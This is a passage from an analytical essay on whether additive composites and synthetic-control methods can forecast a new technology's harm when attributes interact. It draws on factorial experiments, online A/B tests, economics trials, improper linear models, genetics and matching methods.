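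Independence is a doubtful assumption, because active interactions seem to cluster in particular systems. Lloyd's experiment, one of those in the collection, varied seven factors to see how they affected drag, the unwanted force that a wet clutch transmits when disengaged. It supplied about 4% of the collection's possible two-factor interactions (21 of 569) but 14% of the active ones (9 of 63). If active interactions cluster like this, a list of attributes is more likely to have either none or several, so the chance of at least one is lower than the table suggests.

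The clutch also shows that heredity has exceptions. Five of the seven factors had active main effects, and the largest were those of rotation speed and oil viscosity. Grooves in the friction material had almost no average effect on drag, at 0.067 foot-pounds against 3.01 for speed. Yet grooving interacted with all five active factors. Its interaction with speed was 0.914 foot-pounds, so it must have increased drag at one speed and reduced it at the other. An engineer who dropped grooving from the study because it made little difference on average would have missed five of the nine active interactions.

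A forecaster could make the same mistake with technologies. In the earlier example of nuclear weapons, software and a hand tool, all three donors had an outcome of 0, so neither attribute appeared to have an effect. A forecaster who applied heredity to them would conclude that an interaction was very unlikely. With the target included, each attribute has a main effect of 0.5, and heredity would instead suggest that an interaction was more likely. Heredity is a useful guide only if the donors can reveal the main effects.

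These percentages are all base rates, which are most useful when the forecaster knows nothing else about a pair of attributes. For destructive power and cheap copying, Bostrom also gives a causal account, and anyone who accepts it should put the chance of an interaction well above 33%.

### The direction of interactions

Most of the active two-factor interactions that Li found were synergistic. When experimenters set both factors to raise the response, the interaction usually raised it further. When they set both to lower the response, the interaction usually still raised it, so the response fell less than the two main effects implied. The interaction has the same effect in both cases because it depends on the product of the two settings, which stays the same when both are reversed.

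In the clutch experiment, all four active interactions between factors with active main effects had this form. For example, higher speed and thicker oil each increased drag, and together they increased it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

If technologies follow the same pattern, an additive forecast will tend to be too low for a target that scores high on two attributes that both increase harm, which is the error critics of composites worry about most. But even if the pattern holds on average in engineering data, individual pairs can go the other way. The pattern also depends on the scale experimenters use to report their results, since taking logarithms can create or remove interactions.

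### Published experiments and narrow ranges

Li warned that published full factorial experiments may not be typical. They are expensive, so researchers often begin with a cheaper screening experiment, discard the factors that seem to have no effect, and test every combination of only the remaining factors. The percentages of active effects may therefore be too high for systems in general. Li suggested choosing responses at random from many fields and running new full factorial experiments on them, but noted that this would take a lot of resources.

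This bias matters less for composites than for most other uses of the data. A forecaster who discards attributes that seem unimportant is also screening, so screened experiments may resemble a list of chosen attributes more closely than a random collection of experiments would. Publication could introduce a different bias if journals and textbooks prefer striking results, since those might well be interactions.

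A bigger difference is how widely the factors varied. Li thought the regularities arose partly from the physics of the systems and partly from the knowledge of the experimenters, who choose what to vary and by how much. An engineer improving a clutch compares designs that might work. Technologies can differ far more, as nuclear weapons and software do in copying cost.

Interactions grow faster than main effects as the factors' ranges widen. Suppose the response is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c·x₁x₂, with both factors measured from the middle of their ranges. Making both ranges four times as wide multiplies each main effect by 4 but the interaction by 16. An interaction a quarter as large as the main effects would then equal them. The same formula might not hold over the wider range, and a forecaster could compress the range by scoring attributes on a logarithmic scale. Even so, results from small adjustments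 to one machine are weak evidence that interactions stay small when technologies differ by several powers of ten.

Two-level experiments also cannot detect curvature, because a straight line fits any two points. In *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, Weese, Ockuly and colleagues praised the study by Li, Sudarsanam and Frey but noted that it could not show how often second-order effects are active. They therefore analyzed response-surface experiments, which can estimate such effects. Since curvature alone can spoil a composite, finding no interactions in Li's data would not have been enough to justify using one.

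### Simultaneous online experiments

Technology companies have tested for interactions on a far larger scale. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares the two groups' behaviour. Large companies run hundreds of these tests at once, and each user may be in many. If the tests interacted, the result of one would depend on which others were running.

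Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* describes a search for this problem in four major products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. The analysts picked one day for each product and took every pair of tests that ran that day. For every metric, they checked whether the effect of one change differed between users who had and had not received the other. This produced hundreds of thousands of p-values. If no tests interacted, about 5% of these would fall below 0.05 by chance, 0.1% below 0.001, and so on. The actual distribution was very close to that. After a correction for the number of comparisons, three products showed no interactions. In the fourth, the analysts found them in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of metric and test pair, and none of these involved a change that significantly helped one group and significantly harmed the other.

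This is the largest body of evidence for the reply, but we can learn less from it than it seems about pairs of attributes that matter. The study covered every metric for every pair of tests, so it probably included many changes that had little effect on the metric. By Li's figures, interactions between factors that have no effect alone are rare anyway.

Microsoft also acknowledges that the study could have missed small interactions, such as a change that improved a metric by 10% in one group and 11% in the other. The correction for multiple comparisons makes such misses more likely. With 200,000 comparisons and a 5% false discovery rate, a lone interaction would need a p-value below about 0.00000025 to be detected. The company cares little about these differences because it mostly wants to know whether to release a feature. The sign of the effect is usually enough for that decision, whereas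 a composite has to predict the size of an outcome.

Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, found a very different result at a large e-commerce company. They chose 27 tests that mattered to the company's managers and, for each, the 50 other tests that users most often encountered in the same session. The data covered four months and nearly 1.8 billion sessions, and the outcome was whether a session ended in a purchase. On average, 21.4% of the 50 overlapping tests significantly altered the effect of the main test, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Adjusting for the overlapping tests significantly changed the estimated effect in 71% of the 27 tests. In 68%, the usual estimate was positive but the adjusted one was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

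Differences in method could explain much of the gap between the two studies. Microsoft used one day of data per product and applied a severe correction, while Abbasi and colleagues used four months of data and counted any interaction significant at the 5% level. Abbasi and colleagues also looked only at tests that managers considered important and at one outcome the company cared about. That selection is closer to how a forecaster chooses attributes.

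Their figure may overstate true interactions because they recorded whether a user actually encountered the other change during the session, which depends partly on the user's behavior. Only users who reach the checkout page see changes to it. If a new search tool helps committed shoppers more than casual visitors, its effect will seem to depend on the checkout change even if the two don't interact. Abbasi and colleagues controlled for user characteristics, but this may not fully account for these differences in behavior. They also caution that their results come from one company and that others may arrange their tests differently.

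A case from LinkedIn avoids this problem by grouping users by the tests they reached and comparing them within each group. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, agrees that most interactions between online tests are small and designed the method for the exceptions. A team tested new content for one element of a product page and a new layout for the whole page at the same time. The best content raised the conversion rate by 62.3% with the old layout, and the best layout raised it by 48.6% with the old content. Adding these gives 110.9%, but the two changes together raised it by only 96.0%. The standard analysis of the layout test, which averaged over all the content users saw, had estimated the layout's effect at 26.2%.

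The team released both changes. The standard analyses had already identified the same content and layout as the best, so the interaction affected the size of the forecast but not the choice of version. The two changes partly substituted for each other, the opposite of the synergy that Li usually found, so a composite forecast that assumed additivity would have been too high.

Online tests are also a poor model for comparisons among technologies because product teams avoid combinations that they can see will clash. In Microsoft's example, one test turns an advertisement's text red and another turns its background red, which together make the text invisible. Companies can keep such tests apart, although Microsoft did not do so in the products it studied. Nobody keeps troublesome attributes apart across technologies in this way, and inventors may combine two of them precisely because the combination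 does something new.

### Factorial trials in economics

Economists run factorial trials on people, firms and villages, so their outcomes are closer to a technology's social effects than the drag on a clutch is. The online appendix to *Factorial designs, model selection, and (incorrect) inference in randomized experiments* describes one such trial, in which Olken studied corruption in Indonesian villages. Some villages faced a higher chance of an external audit. Separately, some received invitations encouraging people to attend accountability meetings, with or without a way to comment anonymously. A village could therefore receive the audit treatment, one of the meeting treatments, both or neither.

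Researchers can analyse such a trial with a "short" model, which estimates one effect for each treatment and leaves out the interaction, or a "long" model, which includes it. The long model can therefore estimate the effect of audits in villages that receive no other treatment. In the earlier table with outcomes of 10, 15, 20 and 60, and with equal numbers in each cell, the short model would estimate the effect of attribute A as 27.5, which is the average of its effects when B is low and when B is high. The long model would estimate the effect as 10 when B is low. Both figures are correct, but a policymaker who planned to introduce A alone would need the second.

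*Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used the short model, which leaves out interactions. Adding the interactions made more than half of the results from those 19 experiments lose statistical significance.

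This does not mean that more than half of the treatments interacted, because the long model is also less precise. In a trial with four equal groups, the short model compares halves of the sample, while the long model compares quarters, which makes its standard error about 41% larger. A t-statistic of 2.5 would fall to about 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96, even if the interaction were exactly zero. The reanalysis does show that many published findings depended on assuming that there were no interactions, and that the trials were often too small to check this assumption.

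This is a reason for forecasters not to treat a lack of detected interactions as evidence of additivity. The economists had randomised treatments and, unlike a forecaster building a composite, a group that received both treatments at once. The long model can estimate an interaction only because that group exists. When a technology is the first to combine two attributes, no such group exists, so the forecaster must either assume that the interaction is zero or estimate it from another source.

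## The reply that additive forecasts work even when attributes interact

Even a forecaster who expects many interactions can defend additive forecasts, because main effects include much of an interaction's effect. In the earlier two-by-two table, the main effect of attribute A is 17.5 higher than its effect when B is low, which is half of the interaction. An additive formula built from main effects picks up that part of the interaction without a term for it. Psychologists found in the 1960s and 1970s that such formulas can be very accurate, and geneticists later made a similar argument about inherited traits.

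### Outcomes that rise with every attribute

Yntema and Torgerson (1961), in *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, argued that main effects alone will closely approximate an outcome that rises steadily in each attribute. In their experiment, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, elongation and greyness, and learned the true value after each attempt. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the scores on the three attributes. Every term is a product, so an ellipse that scored 0 on two attributes would be worthless whatever its third score. People's estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values, while the sum of the three scores had a correlation of 0.97.

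A short calculation explains why adding works so well. Suppose each score runs evenly from 0 to 1, and let u, v and w be the distances of the three scores from the midpoint of 0.5. The value of an ellipse is then

0.75 + (u + v + w) + (uv + vw + uw).

The first bracket is additive and has a variance of 1/4. The second contains the interactions and has a variance of only 1/48, because the products of two distances that never exceed 0.5 are small. The additive part accounts for 12/13 of the variance, or 92%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.96. If the scores ran from 1 to 7 in equal steps instead, the correlation would be 0.97.

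The psychologist Robyn Dawes extended the argument in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), which reported simulations in which linear formulas closely fitted many nonlinear rules, provided that the outcome rose with each attribute at every level of the others. Measurement error also helps linear formulas. Dawes and a colleague examined an extreme rule in which the outcome is 1 if two attributes both exceed a threshold and 0 otherwise. With perfect measurements, the boundary between the two outcomes has a sharp corner. As the scores become noisier, the best boundary a forecaster can draw rounds off and approaches a straight line. A forecaster who can score destructive power and copying cost only roughly would therefore gain less from a formula with a sharp corner, even if the real relationship has one.

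Deterrence may violate the condition that the outcome always rises as an attribute increases. Making a weapon more destructive might reduce the harm if a few states hold it, by making them more reluctant to fight, but would probably increase the harm if millions of people hold it.

A high correlation would not reveal such a reversal. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) constructed error-free ratings from two test scores. Raising the second score from 1 to 3 added 10 points to the rating when the first score was 1, but subtracted 4 points when the first score was 8. An additive formula had a correlation of 0.930 with the ratings, even though it gets the direction of the second score's effect wrong when the first score is 8. A standard multiplicative formula had a lower correlation, 0.899, although the ratings were perfectly multiplicative once both scores and the ratings were measured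 from suitable zero points.

### Crude formulas and expert judges

Seven years after the 1972 talk, Dawes compared additive formulas with human judges in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A proper linear model chooses the weights that best fit known outcomes, as regression does. An improper one gets its weights in some other way, such as setting them all equal or taking them from a regression that predicts an expert's judgements instead of the real outcomes. Dawes and Corrigan had also tried random weights, building 10,000 such models for each study and fixing only the sign of each weight in advance.

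In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would later be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. In the second and third, 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon used ten measures to predict the first-year grades of 90 other students at Illinois. In the fourth, an admissions committee's ratings served as predictions of how the faculty at Oregon would later rate its students. The fifth was the ellipse experiment. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome. The correlations in the regression column are for cases not used to fit the weights.

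| Prediction | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

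Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat regression in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. The committee's 0.19 is less certain than the other figures because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. Regression did poorly because small samples give unstable weights. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per attribute to beat equal weights. By that rule, a forecaster with five attributes would need 75 to 100 past technologies before adding any interactions.

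These results are good evidence for scoring attributes separately and combining them with a formula. Experts know which attributes matter but combine them badly. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features and then rated the overall severity. A regression on the features they had coded predicted how long the patients survived, but their overall ratings did not.

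The results are weaker evidence that interactions can be ignored, because the formulas were compared with human intuition, not with formulas that included interactions. The true rule is known only in the ellipse experiment. In the other four, equal weights explained at most 36% of the variance, and the remaining variance could reflect chance, missing attributes or interactions.

One of Dawes's own examples uses an interaction. Loan officers trying to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Dawes calls this ratio the simplest possible improper model, but it is not additive in its two parts, since the effect of an extra dollar of assets depends on the firm's liabilities. Someone who understood bankruptcy had already included the interaction by using the ratio as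 the attribute.

### Ranking cases and predicting amounts

Correlation was a reasonable measure of success for Dawes because most of the decisions were choices among options. An admissions committee wants the best applicants and doesn't need to know exactly how well each will do. Hammond and Adelman similarly helped Denver choose a police bullet. Ballistics experts scored the bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, and a formula weighted the three scores equally because policymakers could not agree on their relative importance. The chosen bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure people.

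A composite has to predict an amount for one case. Forecasts that were all ten times too low would correlate perfectly with the actual amounts, but would be useless to someone deciding how much to spend on defences.

Crude weights can also fail at ranking. If two attributes are uncorrelated, giving the first twice the weight of the second produces scores that correlate at 0.80 with those from the opposite weighting. Dawes notes that scores remain insensitive to the choice of weights as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. If the attributes have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two sets of scores drops to 0.50, and at −0.8 it drops to 0. If deadlier weapons have usually cost more, destructive power and cheapness are negatively correlated in the historical record, and the choice of weights matters a great deal.

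### The best additive fit to a product

The gap between average accuracy and accuracy for a particular target is easy to see when the outcome is the product of two attributes, x and y. Suppose technologies are spread evenly over the unit square, so that every combination of scores from 0 to 1 is equally common. The product can be written as

xy = (x/2 + y/2 − 1/4) + (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2).

The first bracket is the best additive fit. The rest is pure interaction, which averages zero at every value of x and at every value of y, so no additive formula could account for any of it. The variance of xy is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144, and the variance of the remainder is (1/12)² = 1/144. The additive fit therefore accounts for 6/7 of the variance, or 86%, even though the outcome is a pure product.

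At the corner (1, 1), however, the fit gives 0.75 and the truth is 1. The error of 0.25 is three times the typical (root mean square) error of about 0.08. The error is the same size at the other corners, where the truth is 0 but the fit gives 0.25 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −0.25 at (0, 0). A forecaster who knew only that the formula explained 86% of the variance would trust it too much for a target that is extreme on both attributes.

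An error of 25% might still be acceptable, but the calculation assumes that the forecaster has data from every part of the square, including technologies close to the target. If no past technology scores above 0.5 on both attributes, the best straight-line fit to the rest of the square still explains about 75% of the variance there, but it predicts only 0.52 at (1, 1). Letting each attribute have its own curve lowers the prediction to 0.44. The earlier additive fit did well at (1, 1) largely because its data included outcomes nearby.

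A composite can also do worse than the additive formula. Write the outcome as m(x) = L(x) + r(x), where L is the best linear fit and r is what it misses. When the composite matches the target's attributes exactly, the linear part cancels and the error is

r(x₀) − Σ wⱼ r(xⱼ).

The additive formula's error is only r(x₀). For the target at (0.5, 0.5), the additive fit gives 0.25, which is exactly right. The equal mixture of nuclear weapons and software gives 0, which is 0.25 too low, because the fit overestimates both donors by 0.25 and averaging them doesn't remove the error. Regression on many technologies can average out such errors, but a composite that puts most of its weight on two or three donors cannot. The success of additive formulas therefore doesn't guarantee that composites will work.

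### Rare combinations in genetics

Geneticists have debated a similar question about inherited traits. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, argued that additive effects usually account for more than half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for nearly all of it. They did not infer that genes rarely interact. Part of their explanation is that many genes have one common version and one rare version. Most people who carry a rare version of one gene have the common version of the others, so the rare version has much the same effect in nearly everyone who carries it.

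For example, suppose a trait appears only in people who have the "high" version of each of two genes, and a fraction p of people have each high version, independently. The outcome is 1 for people with both and 0 for everyone else. The best additive model then explains a share 2p/(1 + p) of the variance and predicts 2p − p² for someone with both high versions.

| Share with each high version | Share with both | Variance that is additive | Additive fit for people with both (truth: 1) |
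|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 95% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 25% | 67% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 0.19 |

When the high versions are common, almost all of the variance is additive even though neither gene does anything without the other. But for the 1% of people with neither high version, the additive fit predicts −0.81 instead of 0. In both the top and bottom rows, the additive fit is worst for the rarest combination. A technology that is both highly destructive and cheap to copy resembles the bottom row, because that combination is rare or absent in the historical record.

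*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) argues that a large additive share of the variance does not show that genes act additively. The usual analysis gives the additive terms as much of the variance as they can explain and leaves only the remainder for interactions. The paper shows that other ways of coding the same genes, which look like non-additive mechanisms, can also capture most of the variance. An additive formula may still predict well in a population like the one that supplied the data. But forecasts for new combinations depend on the mechanism, so the result removes the main reason for trusting the formula there.

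### Adding the effects of single genes

Experiments that alter two genes at once come closer to the forecaster's problem, because researchers can measure each change alone before predicting the pair. In *Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared several prediction methods using data from human cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They gave the methods all the single-gene results and half of the pair results, then tested how well each predicted the other pairs' effects on gene activity across the cell. Seven deep-learning models all had larger errors than a baseline that added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale.

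This strongly supports starting with an additive forecast. Complex models can in principle learn interactions, but these lost more accuracy through other errors than they gained. The additive baseline still missed every interaction, because it assumes there are none. The researchers detected interactions in about 5,000 (4%) of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and an affected gene. The deep-learning models predicted these interactions no better than a baseline that assumed the cell did not change at all. No method in the comparison was therefore good at predicting interactions, which are the cases that matter most to critics of composites.

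The test was also easier than a technology forecast. Each pair combined two changes that researchers had already made separately in the same kind of cell, while nuclear weapons and software differ in far more than two attributes. The baseline also works differently from an ordinary composite. It adds the two genes' results and subtracts the result for untreated cells, giving weights of 1, 1 and −1. A composite with only non-negative weights would average the two genes' results and predict a smaller change than the baseline does when both effects went in the same direction.

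### Limits on the error

Defenders of synthetic control can also try to prove that the error is small. *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control* derives a limit for regions made up of people, which holds for any non-negative weights that sum to one:

error ≤ ℓ × W.

Here ℓ is the most that a person's expected outcome can change when its causes change by one unit. W is the average distance that people in the synthetic population would have to move to match the real one. The proof considers the worst case, in which the expected outcome of everyone who has to move changes by ℓ for every unit they move. If the two populations nearly match, the error must be small even if outcomes are highly nonlinear.

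In a simulation, the target group had an average age of 45, and the donor groups had average ages of 20, 50, 60, 65 and 70. Ordinary synthetic control gave the 20-year-olds a large weight because their past outcomes happened to resemble the target's. The two groups' outcomes later diverged, so the forecast was wrong. Weights that minimised W relied mainly on the 50-year-olds. These weights fitted past outcomes less well but predicted later outcomes better.

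A technology forecaster can't apply this limit in the same way, because a region contains many kinds of people, while a technology in a composite is usually a single point with one score on each attribute. For single points, W is the weighted average distance from the donors to the target, and it stays large when distant donors have the right average. If the outcome is the product of two attributes and we measure distance by adding the differences on the two scores, ℓ is 1. Nuclear weapons at (1, 0) and software at (0, 1) are both at a distance of 1 from the target at (1, 1), so the limit on the error is 1. The actual error is also 1, which is the largest possible error.

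The method also requires data on every cause of the outcome. For the California tobacco programme, the researchers described each state's population using 224 categories of age, race and sex. When they tested the method on states without the programme, cigarette sales in Colorado and Massachusetts fell outside the predicted limits even before 1988, so the data must have left out some causes.

A second limit allows for unmeasured causes but assumes that their effects add to those of the measured causes, which rules out interactions between the two. It also assumes that the two kinds of cause are independent within each state. Calculating this limit requires a record of past outcomes, which a new technology lacks.

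Ferguson and Ross (2020) take a more practical approach in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*. They predict each donor from the other donors, measure how far the weights were from weights that would have predicted it correctly, and assume that the target's weights are no further off than a chosen donor's. In the tobacco data, a synthetic Virginia closely followed the real state before 1989 but predicted its sales in 2000 poorly. Another mixture fitted the earlier years only slightly less well and predicted 2000 exactly. For Delaware, no mixture both fitted the earlier years well and predicted 2000 exactly.

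A forecaster could run the same check on past technologies, whose outcomes are known, and it would give a better estimate of the likely error than a perfect match on attributes does. But the check assumes that the target is no harder to predict than a donor, which is least plausible when the target combines attributes that no donor combined. An ordinary composite of the other donors cannot reproduce even the donor with the highest outcome, as was the case for New Hampshire in the tobacco study.

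### Whether a technology is a population

The argument from pooling people would be stronger if a technology were also a population. One could treat it as a collection of uses, each with its own cost and potential for harm, and define the outcome as the average harm per use. Shi and colleagues show that such an average can be linear in the mix of uses even if the harm from each use is a highly nonlinear function of its attributes. But the outcome has to be an average. In their simulations, synthetic control predicted groups' average outcomes well but failed for their medians, because the median of two pooled groups is not generally a weighted average of their medians.

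The attributes would have to change as well. Shi and colleagues explain that the percentage of young adults in a state can be a suitable attribute for matching, while the average age may not be, since two states with the same average age can have very different mixes of people. In another simulation, they matched groups on past outcomes, and adding ten averages of personal characteristics raised the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.14 to 0.24. The averages slightly improved the fit to past data, so checking that fit would not have exposed the problem. A single score for a technology's copying cost is much more like an average age than a percentage of young adults.

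A forecaster would instead need to know what share of each technology's uses fell into each type, where a type is a combination of attributes, such as very destructive and cheap to copy. Ten attributes, each low or high, make 1,024 types. Shi and colleagues require at least as many donors as there are types whose shares differ between the target and the donors, and their prediction errors rose sharply once there were more types than donors. They also require that every type found in the target appear in at least one donor. If no past technology had uses that were both very destructive and cheap to copy, pooling past technologies could not reproduce a target that has such uses.

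Some outcomes come closer to meeting these conditions than others. The share of firms that use a new machine is an average over firms, and similar firms might respond to the machine in similar ways. But the argument also assumes that each firm's decision depends only on its own characteristics. A telephone is more useful when other people have one, so the same firm might buy it in one market and not in another. Harm from weapons also depends on how other people act, because one attack can provoke retaliation or lead governments to restrict the materials. The collapse of a civilisation is even further from an average over separate uses, because a few uses could cause a collapse that affects everyone.

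## The reply that matching can take interactions into account

If two attributes interact, a forecaster can require the composite to match their combination as well as each attribute separately, use only donors that closely resemble the target, or try to estimate the nonlinear relationship. Economists and statisticians have developed versions of all three approaches for synthetic control. These methods can remove much of the interpolation bias when the donor pool covers the area around the target, but there is little relevant data for them when no donor comes near the target's combination of attributes.

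### Matching on the product of two attributes

The simplest approach is to add a third attribute, the product of the first two. The forecaster has to calculate this product for each donor and then average the products. For example, in an equal mixture of nuclear weapons at (1, 0) and software at (0, 1), each donor's product is 0, so the average product is 0. Multiplying the average scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would instead give 0.25.

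Suppose each corner of the unit square has a donor and the target is at (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25. Only the donor at (1, 1) has a product above 0, so its weight must be 0.25. For the average destructive ceiling to be 0.5, that donor and nuclear weapons must together have half the weight, so nuclear weapons also receive 0.25. By the same reasoning, software receives 0.25, which leaves 0.25 for the hand tool. If the outcome is the product of the two scores, the forecast is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is correct. Without the product as a third attribute, two other mixtures matched this target equally well and gave forecasts of 0 and 0.5.

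The same method works anywhere in the square. For a target at (a, b), the weights are ab on the donor at (1, 1), a(1 − b) on nuclear weapons, (1 − a)b on software and (1 − a)(1 − b) on the hand tool. None is negative, and they sum to one. They give the right forecast whenever the outcome is a constant plus some multiple of each score and of their product, because the outcome is then linear in the three matched attributes. The forecaster doesn't need to know the size or sign of the interaction. The starting point of each scale doesn't matter either, because adding a constant to the first score changes the product by a multiple of the second score, which already matches.

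When the target is at (1, 1) and no donor is, including the product in the matching exposes the mismatch but can't correct it. Weights of 1 on nuclear weapons, 1 on software and −1 on the hand tool match the target on both attributes, but the weighted sum of the donors' products is 0, while the target's product is 1. No other weights would do better, since all three donors have a product of 0.

A donor part of the way to the corner would help in principle. If the pool also had a technology at (0.5, 0.5) with an outcome of 0.25, a weight of 4 on it and −1 on each of the other three would match all three attributes and give the correct forecast of 1. However, an error of 0.1 in that donor's outcome would move the forecast by 0.4. The forecaster would also have to assume that the relationship stays the same all the way to the corner. Non-negative weights could not match the target, because a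 weighted average of the donors' products can't exceed the highest product in the pool.

The number of products also grows quickly. Mühlbach and Nielsen (2021), in *Tree-based synthetic control methods*, calculate that ten variables produce 285 terms if an analyst includes every power and product up to the third order. Each additional term makes an exact match harder to find, and *Synthetic Control* (2026) already describes a target outside the donors' convex hull as the usual case. A forecaster would therefore have to pick a few products for theoretical reasons. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to include the product of destructive ceiling and ease of copying, but this approach would miss any interaction that nobody thought of.

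### Choosing donors close to the target

Nearest-neighbour matching doesn't require the forecaster to guess which attributes interact. It ranks the donors by their distance from the target and gives equal weight to the closest few. Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, explain how it differs from synthetic control. Suppose the expected outcome changes by at most c for each unit of distance. Then

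extrapolation bias ≤ c × (distance from the composite to the target)

and, for weights that match the target exactly,

interpolation bias ≤ c × (average distance from the donors to the target, using the same weights).

Synthetic control chooses weights that minimise the first distance, while nearest-neighbour matching minimises the second.

Close donors help because even a strong interaction has little effect over a small area. On the unit square, donors at (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an outcome of 0.24, so an equal mixture of them gives a forecast of 0.24 for the target at (0.5, 0.5). The true outcome there is 0.25. The mixture of nuclear weapons and software gave a forecast of 0. The closer donors are five times nearer to the target, and their error is 25 times smaller.

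*The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (Tian, 2021) also shows, with a single attribute, that using donors close to the target can matter more than avoiding negative weights. The target scores 5, three donors score 1, 6 and 7, and the outcome follows an S-shaped curve. With only non-negative weights, an exact match has to use the distant donor at 1, and the forecast misses by about 0.5. Weights of 2 on the donor at 6 and −1 on the donor at 7 also match exactly, and the forecast misses by about 0.2.

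Coarsened exact matching is stricter. The forecaster divides each attribute into bands, such as low, medium and high, and uses only donors in the same band as the target on every attribute. All the donors then share the target's combination of bands, so the forecast accounts for interactions between bands, including those among three or more attributes. Interactions within a band can still cause errors. However, five attributes with three bands each create 243 possible combinations, and a pool of a few dozen technologies would leave most of them empty.

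The two methods fail differently when the target is at (1, 1) and no donor is near it. Nearest-neighbour matching uses nuclear weapons and software, so its forecast is again 0. Coarsened exact matching produces no forecast, which at least shows the forecaster that the pool contains no comparable case.

Pickett and colleagues doubt that favouring similar donors helps much in practice. In many of their simulations, a simpler model without this preference did at least as well as synthetic control. But they generated the outcomes from linear models, where dissimilar donors do no harm as long as their average matches the target. They acknowledge that highly nonlinear outcomes need more research.

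### Blending matching with synthetic control

Kellogg and colleagues combine the two methods because their weaknesses are opposite. Let M be the forecast from nearest-neighbour matching and S the forecast from synthetic control. The blended forecast is

φM + (1 − φ)S

where φ is between 0 and 1. When φ is 0 the blend is ordinary synthetic control, and when it is 1 the blend is pure matching.

They choose φ by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data that it did not use. For the Spanish regions, they used data from 1960 to 1964 to forecast income in 1965, then data up to 1965 to forecast 1966, and so on to 1969. If Y is the actual income in each test year, the value of φ with the smallest total squared error is

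φ = Σ(M − S)(Y − S) / Σ(M − S)²

where the sums run over the test years. If the result is below 0 or above 1, they use 0 or 1 instead. They repeat the calculation for different numbers of neighbours and keep the combination with the smallest error.

For example, suppose synthetic control forecasts 10 and 12 in two test years, matching forecasts 14 in both, and the actual values are 11 and 13. Then φ is (4 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(4² + 2²), or 0.3. The blended forecasts are 11.2 and 12.6, which are closer to the actual values in both years than either method's forecasts.

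Penalized synthetic control, an older alternative by Abadie and L'Hour, uses a single set of weights chosen both to match the target well and to avoid distant donors. A penalty determines how much distance counts. The blend instead averages two separate sets of weights.

Kellogg and colleagues compared the methods in a placebo test. They treated Spanish regions other than the Basque Country as if terrorism had begun in each in 1970, so a perfect method would find no effect. In their 2020 draft, which covered 16 regions from 1970 to 1973, the average squared error was higher than the blend's by 24% for matching, 27% for synthetic control and 21% for penalized synthetic control.

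The published version dropped three regions whose past incomes synthetic control fitted badly, extended the forecasts to 1997, and matched on 13 regional characteristics, whereas the draft matched only on past incomes. The table shows the average errors in 1986 dollars per person, first for the forecasts and then for the fit to the years before 1970. Penalized synthetic control appears twice because the published version tried two ways of deciding how much each characteristic should count.

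| Method | Forecast error, 1970–1997 | Error in fit, 1960–1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | $261 | $47 |
| Synthetic control | $289 | $28 |
| Penalized, original importance weights | $300 | $40 |
| Matching | $496 | $253 |
| Penalized, standardised characteristics | $526 | $272 |

The blend still had the lowest error, but only about 10% below that of synthetic control. It did better than synthetic control in seven of the 13 regions, worse in five and the same in one. Its error was at most $16 higher where it did worse, and $116 lower in Asturias, where it improved most. This suggests that blending is useful protection against a bad composite, although 13 regions of one country are a small sample. Matching alone did much worse, mainly because some regions had no close neighbour. In Catalonia its error was $1,351, compared with $252 for synthetic control.

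The two versions also give different estimates for the Basque Country. In the draft, the blend estimated that terrorism had reduced income per head by $144 in 1975, compared with $47 under synthetic control, and the draft presented this difference as substantial. In the published version, cross-validation set φ to 0, which made the blend identical to synthetic control. Both estimated that terrorism had reduced income by an average of $580 per person per year. Matching averaged Catalonia with the much less similar Cantabria and implied that terrorism had raised income by $331 a year.

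### Tuning a method without a record of outcomes

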